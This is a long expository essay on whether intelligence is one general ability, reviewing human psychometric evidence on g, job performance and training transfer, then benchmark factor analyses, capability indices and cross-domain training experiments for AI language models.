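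Researchers who think *g* is a real cause have looked for evidence outside test scores. De la Fuente and colleagues used DNA from up to about 330,000 people per test and found that genetic influences on the seven tests also overlap. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average across the tests. The figure was 95% for a task that involves joining numbers and letters in alternating order, but 9% for reaction time. The researchers linked 30 regions of the genome to genetic *g*, and found 24 whose pattern of effects did not fit with acting through *g*.

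Much of the genetic influence on school skills is also separate from general intelligence (*g*). *Multi-polygenic score prediction of mathematics, reading, and language abilities* estimated from 5,000 pairs of twins that genes explained 53% of the variation in these skills at age 12, and 40% after the researchers adjusted for *g*.

The shared genetic influence is good evidence that the positive manifold is more than a by-product of schooling or test design. It does not show that there is a single general ability, because models without one can also explain it. In Thomson's model, a gene that improves one element affects every test that uses it. In the mutualism model, a gene that improves vocabulary also improves reasoning, because vocabulary helps reasoning develop.

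Studying brain damage comes closer to an experiment, since the damage clearly came before the low scores. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) studied 473 patients with damage to limited areas of the brain. A statistical model with *g* fitted their scores better than one with only separate but correlated abilities. Low *g* was associated with damage around the junction of three lobes in the left hemisphere and with broken connections across that hemisphere. After the researchers separated out *g*, maps of the areas important for language, memory and other specific abilities overlapped less.

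That is consistent with a general ability that has a physical basis, but also with a place where many different processes meet. Closing a motorway junction delays journeys across a region, even though the journeys have no common purpose. Van der Maas and colleagues think it plausible that overlap, mutual reinforcement and a few especially central processes all contribute to *g*. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

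### Test scores and job performance

Whatever *g* is, it helps predict how well people do outside of tests. In their 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported that general mental ability correlates more strongly with job performance in more complex jobs.

| Type of job | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 |
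| Complex technical | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 |

Workers' output also varies more in complex jobs. Hunter, Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated in 1990 that a worker one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84% of colleagues) produces 19% more than average in simple jobs and 48% more in the most complex ones. Multiplying these percentages by the correlations between ability and job performance gives a rough estimate that one standard deviation of extra ability, or 15 IQ points, would mean about 4% more output in an unskilled job and 28% more in a professional one.

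Those correlations are probably too high. In 2022, Paul Sackett and his colleagues recalculated them in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and lowered the overall correlation between mental ability and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. At a correlation of 0.51, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers is also the better performer about 67% of the time, compared with about 60% at 0.31.

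Most of the dispute is over how to correct for the applicants whom employers didn't hire. If a firm hires only applicants with high test scores, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' did, which makes the relationship between ability and performance look weaker. Researchers correct for this by estimating how much more the applicants' scores varied. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.25. Correcting for unreliable supervisor ratings raises it to about 0.32, and assuming that applicants' scores were one and a half times as spread out as employees' raises it further, to 0.46.

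Sackett and his colleagues argued that the second step is usually a mistake, because most of the studies tested existing employees whom the firm had chosen in some other way. Suppose a firm hires the top tenth of its applicants based on an interview, and interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores. The spread of test scores will be only about 11% narrower among those hired than among applicants, while the older correction assumed it would be about a third narrower. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that selection can still narrow the range substantially in such studies, so omitting the correction gives too low a figure.

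Sackett's side has the better argument about the typical study, though the true figure may be somewhat above 0.31. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues combined 113 studies from this century and got a lower figure, 0.22. If the old correction was too large for every kind of job, all the figures in the table should shrink but stay in the same order, and ability would still matter more in complex work. If the correlations were 40% lower, the gain from one standard deviation of ability would be about 3% in unskilled jobs and 17% in professional ones.

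### Do the gains run out at the top?

Intelligence predicts income less well than it predicts education. In a 2007 meta-analysis of long-term studies, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze found correlations of about 0.2 with income and 0.56 with education.

In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

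The Swedish study measured how able high earners are, rather than how much able people earn, so its result can look like diminishing returns even if extra ability keeps helping. Suppose 100 brilliant people each have a 10% chance of reaching a top job, and 10,000 fairly bright people each have a 1% chance. On average, 10 brilliant people and 100 fairly bright people will get there. Most people at the top will be only fairly bright, even though brilliant people were ten times as likely to reach it. The Swedish result is good evidence that luck, family background or other qualities largely decide who earns the most, but weaker evidence that extra intelligence stops helping.

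In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris examined outcomes for 48,558 people in four British and American studies. Most benefits rose roughly in a straight line with ability, and they found no point above which more ability became useless or harmful.

Since the early 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has examined higher levels of ability by giving the SAT, an American university entrance test for 17-year-olds, to gifted children of 12 or 13. Such children often score near the maximum on ordinary school tests, but the SAT showed large differences even within the top 1%.

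*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), by Kimberley Robertson and colleagues, compared the top and bottom quarters of this top 1%. Decades later, the top quarter were more likely to have earned a doctorate, published scientific research, obtained a patent and reached a high income. Among 320 children who had scored at a level expected of one in 10,000 people, 44% held doctorates by age 38, compared with about 2% of Americans.

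High early scores also lead to better universities and more encouragement, which may explain some of the gap. But in another analysis from the same project, scores at age 13 predicted patents and scientific publications even among people with the same level of degree. So for scientific achievement, there is no sign that the returns to higher scores disappear within the tested range. As in trading, though, some of these rewards are competitive, so society may gain less than the individuals do.

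### Chess, music and working memory

If people with high *g* are better at nearly everything, demanding practice at one task might raise *g* and so improve performance on the rest. Psychologists call improvement on a similar task near transfer, as when learning Spanish makes Italian easier. They call improvement on a very different task far transfer, as it would be if learning Spanish improved someone's geometry.

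The gains from practice can be narrow. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a student known as S.F. who began with an ordinary memory and could repeat about seven random digits. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to read groups of digits as race times, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a good time for a mile. His memory in general had not improved, and when the experimenters switched from digits to letters, he managed about six.

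Research on chess lessons at first seemed more promising. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that children who took chess lessons improved by about a third of a standard deviation more than other children in school subjects and mental tests. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group an equally new and exciting activity, so the benefit could have come from attention and enthusiasm. A large trial in England avoided some of these problems by randomly choosing which of 100 primary schools would teach chess. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had learned chess were no better at mathematics than the others.

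Sala and Gobet (2020) came to a similar conclusion about music in *Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training With Children*, which combined 54 studies of nearly 7,000 children. Studies that lacked random assignment and gave the comparison group no alternative activity showed a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations, but the gain was close to zero in the better-designed studies. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that a small benefit remains.

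Working memory training should be the most likely kind to produce far transfer, because working memory is so closely tied to *g*. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of one popular exercise, in which people watch a stream of items and say whether each matches the one a few steps back. They found a gain of about 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests, or three to four IQ points. A larger review by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016), *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*, covered 145 comparisons. Training reliably improved other memory tasks, but it produced no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

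Across these reviews, the benefit generally shrinks as the new task becomes less like the old one and as the experiment becomes more careful. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth suggested the likely reason in 1901, which is that practice carries over only as far as two tasks have elements in common. Much of what a chess player learns is about particular arrangements of pieces, which never come up in algebra.

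School is the main exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But an earlier study by Ritchie and other colleagues suggested that schooling improves particular skills that the tests measure rather than *g*. School also teaches reading, arithmetic and much else for thousands of hours, so a broad gain could be many narrow gains added together.

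### Why talent is broad but practice is narrow

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. This doesn't imply that practice on one test transfers to others, because differences between people can have different causes from changes within one person. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that test, and that these parts are independent and vary equally across people. Scores on any two tests then correlate at 0.5. If practice on one test adds ten points to everyone's specific part, only their scores on that test rise. The correlation is still 0.5 because everyone gained the same amount.

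Genes, health and early upbringing affect many abilities at once, so they can make some people better than others at all of them. Practice mostly adds knowledge and habits that fit one task. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes the usual theory of *g* as implying that the benefits of a higher *g* transfer across tasks. That may well be true of anything that raised *g* itself, but the training studies suggest that practice at a single task rarely raises it.

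Weak transfer is harder to reconcile with the mutualism theory, in which improving one ability should help the others. In the example with three abilities, an outside influence that raises one by ten points raises each of the others by 2.5, which is more than most training studies suggest. The effect is smaller with more abilities. With 100, each needs to add less than 1% of its level to each of the others to produce correlations of 0.5, and a ten-point gain in one raises each of the rest by only about 0.8, which few experiments could detect. Van der Maas and colleagues note that weak links are enough for their model, and that transfer during children's development is often weak.

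### Beyond the human range

All this evidence describes differences among members of one species, whose brains are built in much the same way. Factor analysis can only detect things that vary from person to person. Everyone needs oxygen to solve equations, for example, but oxygen doesn't appear in *g* because nearly everyone who takes a test has enough of it. Similarly, a feature that all human minds share could matter enormously for intelligence without showing up in the correlations between test scores. Changing that feature might improve every ability or only one.

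IQ cannot provide the missing scale for minds far above people either, because it is essentially a ranking. Test designers fit that ranking to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the top person among eight billion would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 300 would correspond to a rank in a population far larger than any that has ever lived, and we could not infer from it what someone with that score could do.

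Abilities may even be less closely related towards the top of the human range. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found that mental tests correlated more strongly among people with low IQs than among people with high ones. Later studies have mostly found a weaker effect, and researchers still argue over how much of it comes from the design of the tests. Among the mathematically precocious children, those whose mathematical scores were well above their verbal scores were more likely to obtain patents, and those with the opposite pattern were more likely to write books.

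The straight-line trends in the studies of achievement cover only abilities up to about the one-in-10,000 level, less than four standard deviations above the average. Extending them to a mind far above that would need a separate reason to think that whatever makes one person more able than another can keep increasing, and that further increases would still help with the same range of tasks.

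## Do AI systems have one general ability?

Researchers study this question in AI much as psychologists study it in people. They test models on a set of benchmarks and measure how strongly scores on each benchmark correlate with scores on the others. Nearly all the correlations are positive, as they are in people. For example, a model that does well on graduate-level science questions usually does well at programming too.

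Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as another programming test would.

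### How many dimensions?

Early studies disagreed about how many abilities explain these correlations. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which were reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance. It correlated at about 0.6 with model size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Krakauer notes that Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" a better name for the factor than "intelligence", because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

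Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that the number of factors a study finds depends as much on its rule for deciding which factors are real as on the data. One team with a looser rule counted eight. But nearly every study finds one factor much larger than the rest. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. In the UK Biobank study of people, *g* accounted for only 27%.

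Zhu used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 model configurations, where a configuration is one model at one effort setting. Only 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among those, the first principal component held 79% of the variance. This adds little to the correlations themselves, because if every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

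The 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, which gives 81%.

Zhu tested whether the four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something the academic tests miss. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. But when Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a single average score. This small advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well. A single score therefore captures most of what distinguishes these models, but probably not all of it.

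In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions instead of total scores. They compared six possible structures using data from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. Their preferred structure has a general factor that affects every question, plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor, but size made little difference to most of the benchmark factors, with a test of broad knowledge the main exception. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the instruction-following factor and tended to do worse on the factor for reasoning about stories. Some skills may therefore trade off against each other even while the overall score rises.

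### Claudiness

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used newer and more varied benchmarks and found a smaller second component. The first component explained about half the variance in scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was high for models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, in which a model takes many steps by itself, and low for models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics.

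The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. Still, the pattern fits what people generally believed about Anthropic's priorities at the time. Psychologists have no equivalent finding, because nobody designs groups of people to be good at particular tasks such as office work.

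### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

Krakauer thinks AI models are becoming more specialised even as they improve overall. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped them by release period. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later models. The last period began when developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer.

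The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence, because the last group contains only four models. With four models and four tests, the first component would typically account for around 60% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The best models were also approaching the maximum score on some of these tests by then, and when every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly noise. When Krakauer instead kept all the earlier models and added each new one in turn, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

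He also removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average, so it need not reflect trade-offs between skills. Once the general factor is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that scores above average on one test must score below average on the others overall. With five equally weighted tests, this forces an average correlation of −0.25.

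Scores in competition mathematics remained positively correlated with scores in graduate-level science, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming. Some of these pairings changed from one period to the next, so they may partly reflect how developers were training their models at the time.

### What makes the general factor look large

Among children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Studies of AI usually analyze models from several years together, and newer models are better at nearly everything.

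Improvement from older to newer models can by itself create a large general factor. Suppose ten old models average 30 on each of two tests and ten new ones average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Even if scores on the two tests are uncorrelated within each group, they will correlate at 0.8 across all 20 models.

Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 sets of difficult questions, from sarcasm to logic puzzles. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Several researchers have tried to remove the influence of size or release date and measure what is left.

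| Study | Correction | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First of three factors' share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

By the formula above, Kearns's correction would reduce the first component's share from about 66% to 51%. Zhu's estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the change that runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points instead of 15.

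A large general factor survives all three corrections, but none of the corrected figures is the true size of a general ability. The corrections may remove too much, because if developers improved a single deep ability every year, adjusting for release date would remove much of that ability's effect. They may also remove too little, because two models of the same size and age can still differ in how much their developers spent on training.

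Other influences are harder to adjust for. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, and training on more of it can raise scores in many subjects at once. They also know which benchmarks customers look at and try to improve on many of them before each release. The 4,000 open models are also far from independent, because many are modified or merged versions of a few originals. The analysis therefore resembles a study of thousands of people who mostly come from a handful of families.

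### Eighteen scales chosen in advance

Factor analysis misses any ability that does not vary among the test-takers. This is a bigger problem in AI than in psychology because the models keep changing, and the number of factors can change with them even if the tests stay the same. The ADeLe Team, which developed a different way to test AI, thinks this problem and narrow sets of benchmarks help explain why Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić found one.

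Its own method starts from a list of 18 abilities and types of knowledge, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. For each one, experts wrote a guide for rating how much of it a question demands. A question might need a lot of chemistry but very little attention. Once every question has 18 ratings, researchers can see at what level of each demand a model starts to fail.

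The ratings predict results on unfamiliar tasks fairly well. Given one question that GPT-4o would answer correctly and one it would get wrong, both from kinds of task not used to fit the predictions, the method gives the first a higher chance of success about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also checked 14 benchmarks against their designers' aims. For nine of them, the abilities the designers claimed to test did not overlap at all with the abilities the team found the benchmarks measured. If several benchmarks with different names all mostly test knowledge, their scores will correlate even if the models have no general ability.

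The 18 scales are more useful for measuring what a model can do than for explaining why its scores rise together. A model could improve on all 18 because one underlying ability improved, or because its developer worked on each.

### One deep ability or many separate purchases?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same model scores across tasks. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

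AI ability has looked specific to one task at some times and general at others. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would need less if one general ability were enough for every task. But they might buy such data even in a fairly deep world, since a model with strong general ability would still have to learn industry-specific facts, such as the tax code for accounting.

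Testing many models on something unusual that none of them had trained for could tell the two apart. In the deep world, the models with the highest general scores should also do best on the new test, while in the contingent world general scores should predict little. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The published examples may also be misleading, because tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention than tests on which they do as well as expected.

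Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect in the deep world. But for one of the tests, a set of abstract picture puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09, and with ten models its true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. The tests are of well-known kinds, so some models may have been trained on similar ones.

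The same experiments show that people and models can get similar scores for quite different reasons, so a general factor in AI may not be the same thing as *g* in people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. The 11 human volunteers lost points mainly because they forgot earlier moves, and they did almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. The models had a full record from the start, but several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same boxes.

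Training a model on one skill and measuring its other skills tests more directly whether AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones. The benchmark scores alone are consistent with a mixture, in which some improvements help with many tasks and others with only a few.

In the deep world, an AI that could outdo every mathematician would probably be very good at military strategy too. In the contingent world, it would be good at strategy only if somebody had trained it in strategy, and skills would lag if nobody paid to develop them or if good training data did not exist. Progress would then be more expensive, but not necessarily narrow. Epoch sees no limit in principle to how many skills developers could add, and expects broad improvement to continue for as long as developers can afford it.

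### One score for every model

The general factor makes a single overall score useful, whatever its cause. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI. Almost no model has scores on all 41, so Epoch links the benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one. For example, if an old model and a mid-level model both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the mid-level model and a new model both have scores on a hard one, Epoch can place the old and new models on the same scale even though they have no benchmark in common.

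The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The numbers on the final scale are a matter of choice. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150 because Epoch set them there.

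A single scale works much less well once it includes people. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Whichever ranks higher on a single scale should do better at both tasks, so there is no correct way to rank most people against these models.

### Four scales for people and machines

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a statistical model that rates test-takers on four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as well as strong high-school students. Each benchmark has four weights for how much it depends on each ability. The statistical model adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and converts the result into an expected score, allowing for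 lucky guesses. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Advanced chemistry, biology and mathematics | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
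| Older question answering | School science and reading questions | Unknown, because nobody had tested recent models |

The human lead on visual puzzles may already have gone, since GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came after this analysis.

AI's lead on science tests overstates its ability to do science. Every model from 2023 onwards scored higher than all the groups of people. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81%, while people with doctorates in the field scored 43%. But a 2023 model could not have replaced a committee of scientists, and the tests seem to measure broad memory more than research ability.

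The analysis rests on very little data. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the lab ran the analysis without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of abilities. The lab therefore assumed that a more expert group is at least as good as a less expert one at every ability, and that a new model in a family, such as the next Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before.

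The assumption about experts is reasonable for science questions but less obviously so for visual puzzles, where a chemist may be no better than anyone else. The assumption also partly builds a general ability into the human side of the comparison, so the results cannot be evidence that people have one.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence and about to overtake every group of people in agentic capabilities. Both sets of runs fitted the scores equally well, so choosing between them would require more human test results. Until then, the order of the best models and the people on these two scales is uncertain. The four-scale version still predicted missing scores much better than a single scale did.

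In the model, a strong ability can also make up for a weak one. This suits some tasks, but perfect knowledge can't make up for a surgeon's lack of hand control. The lab tried a version in which a task needs every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but it makes no sense to call them 50% better.

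The Epoch index puts all scores on one scale, but its units depend on the S-shaped formula, which Epoch chose because it is conventional. Under that formula, with α at 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is a gain of one unit, and a rise from 88% to 98% is a gain of nearly two. Under a straight-line formula, the second gain would be less than half the first. Epoch tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well, so the scores don't show which gain was larger.

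Lewis finds a similar problem with time horizons, which METR uses to track progress. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the update added about 1.3, while going from one minute to 293 took more than eight.

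Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the Epoch index has risen in something closer to a straight line. Lewis thinks the two show essentially the same trend on different vertical scales, though people sometimes take the first as a sign of explosive progress and the second as a sign of steady progress. He suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady improvement in a model would produce exponential growth in its time horizon. But he accepts that the improvement itself could equally be called exponential, and the numbers are consistent with both descriptions.

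The tests change along with the models, which makes trends even harder to interpret. Progress on both measures seemed to speed up in 2024, when developers were introducing reasoning models. Benchmark designers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis estimates that these newer tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore have come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, though he calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

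The ADeLe Team makes a related complaint that the Epoch index's scale can shift whenever new models or benchmarks are added. Fixed descriptions of each difficulty level avoid that problem, but they do not guarantee that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from level 3 to level 4.

The lack of units also weakens claims about how far AI could surpass people. As with very high IQs, we can't tell from a forecast that the Epoch index will reach 300 what a model with that score could do. We can still compare performance on a particular task, and sometimes roughly judge the size of the gaps. Most people would agree that a beginner and a professional programmer differ more than two professionals do, even though nobody can express either difference in units of programming ability.

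When a decision depends on how capable AI is, Lewis recommends measuring what people care about as directly as possible. Someone worried about AI and computer security could count successful attacks and look at what insurers charge to cover them. Both are imperfect guides to the risk, but a doubling in premiums at least has a clear meaning, because customers pay twice as much.

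## Does an AI trained on one task get better at others?

A training experiment can show whether learning one subject improves an AI model's performance in another, which correlations between the benchmark scores of finished models cannot. Researchers take two copies of the same model, train one further on a subject such as mathematics, and give both the same tests in other subjects. Because the copies started out identical, any difference beyond chance must come from the extra training.

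Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and a program rewards correct answers. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and an answer with reward r gets the score

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r.

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight answers are right, A is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore builds on what the model can already do at least occasionally.

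*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which has a typical design, trains two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tests them on mathematics, programming, knowledge and planning, and general abilities. One version of the Qwen model also trains on 5,000 programming problems, and comparing it with the mathematics-only version isolates the effect of adding programming. Other versions learn by imitating written solutions (supervised training), which helps separate the effect of the subject from that of the training method.

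### Mathematics, puzzles and code

Training a model on mathematics can improve one of its other skills and harm another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The model's average score on puzzles rose from 9.07% to 24.08%, but it became worse at programming. Training it instead on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised its puzzle average to 21.13%.

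*REASONING GYM* (2025) found broader benefits for a small Qwen model that practised on computer-generated problems. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve following a procedure step by step, raised scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%. The model remained poor at the games, so the algebra gain must have come from something other than skill at them.

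Training on one task may help with others by improving how well a model uses knowledge it already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on one of six fields at a time and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved substantially even when the training came from another field. Scores in logic, in simulating what a program does and in reading tables improved mainly when the model practised those tasks. The paper's explanation is that the model had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and needed only some practice at reasoning to make better use of it.

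*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles all made the model better at mathematics. Training in other fields improved science somewhat but barely improved logic or puzzles. The puzzle result conflicts with the 2025 experiment, in which mathematics training led to a large gain in puzzles. The two studies used different puzzles and models, and a model that starts at 9% may gain a lot just by learning to set out its answers properly.

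In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. So when a Qwen model improves at mathematics after training on puzzles, it may have learned very little from the puzzles.

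Practice helps people less as the new task becomes less like the old one. Similarity also matters for language models, but their pretraining data seems to matter at least as much. Training on one task can improve a model's performance on a very different task if the pretraining data covered that subject well, but may not help with a fairly similar task if it didn't.

The training method also affects how much ability a model loses on other tasks. Maggie Huan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning usually kept their other abilities, while models trained to imitate written solutions often lost some. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) came to a similar conclusion, but found that even reinforcement learning brought only limited gains outside mathematics. One likely reason for the difference between the methods is that reinforcement learning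 favours some of the model's own answers over others, whereas imitation trains it to produce text it would not have written.

Training on varied tasks is a more dependable way to get broad ability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* reports that a model trained on all six fields together generally did about as well in each as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. The mixed model was good at logic because it had trained on logic, so its breadth did not depend on much transfer between fields.

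These models are tiny compared with commercial models, and the experiments train them relatively little. The experiments are good evidence that transfer can be uneven, but weak evidence of how much transfer happens in the largest training runs.

### Does folding proteins teach reasoning?

Protein folding is an unusually clear test of transfer because it looks so unlike ordinary language tasks. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 proteins with known structures. For each protein, the model had to answer 12 questions about the folded shape, such as whether two distant links of the chain touch. A program computed the correct answers from the known structure, and the model learned by supervised training.

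The researchers then removed all the protein equipment and gave the model ten tests that did not involve folding proteins. Its average score rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, or about three more correct answers in a hundred. All ten scores improved, and three training runs gave nearly the same average. The gain was largest, at 6.8 points, on hard questions about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A folded protein is also a kind of network, in which some links of the chain touch others. Gains were below one point on a test of laboratory work and on one of the two chemistry tests.

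| What the model practised | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Questions about real protein shapes | +3.23 points |
| The same questions, with answers from a random shape | +0.92 |
| Copying answer codes | −0.09 |
| The same questions, with answers from other proteins | −0.27 |

The last three rows are controls. Their gains were smaller than the first row's, which suggests that the model learned something from real structure beyond how to answer questions in this format, though the experiment does not show what. In a simpler version of the training, a two-billion-parameter model gained 5.41 points, a four-billion one 4.84 and the nine-billion one 3.22. Larger models may have less to learn from this kind of practice. One model from another family did not improve.

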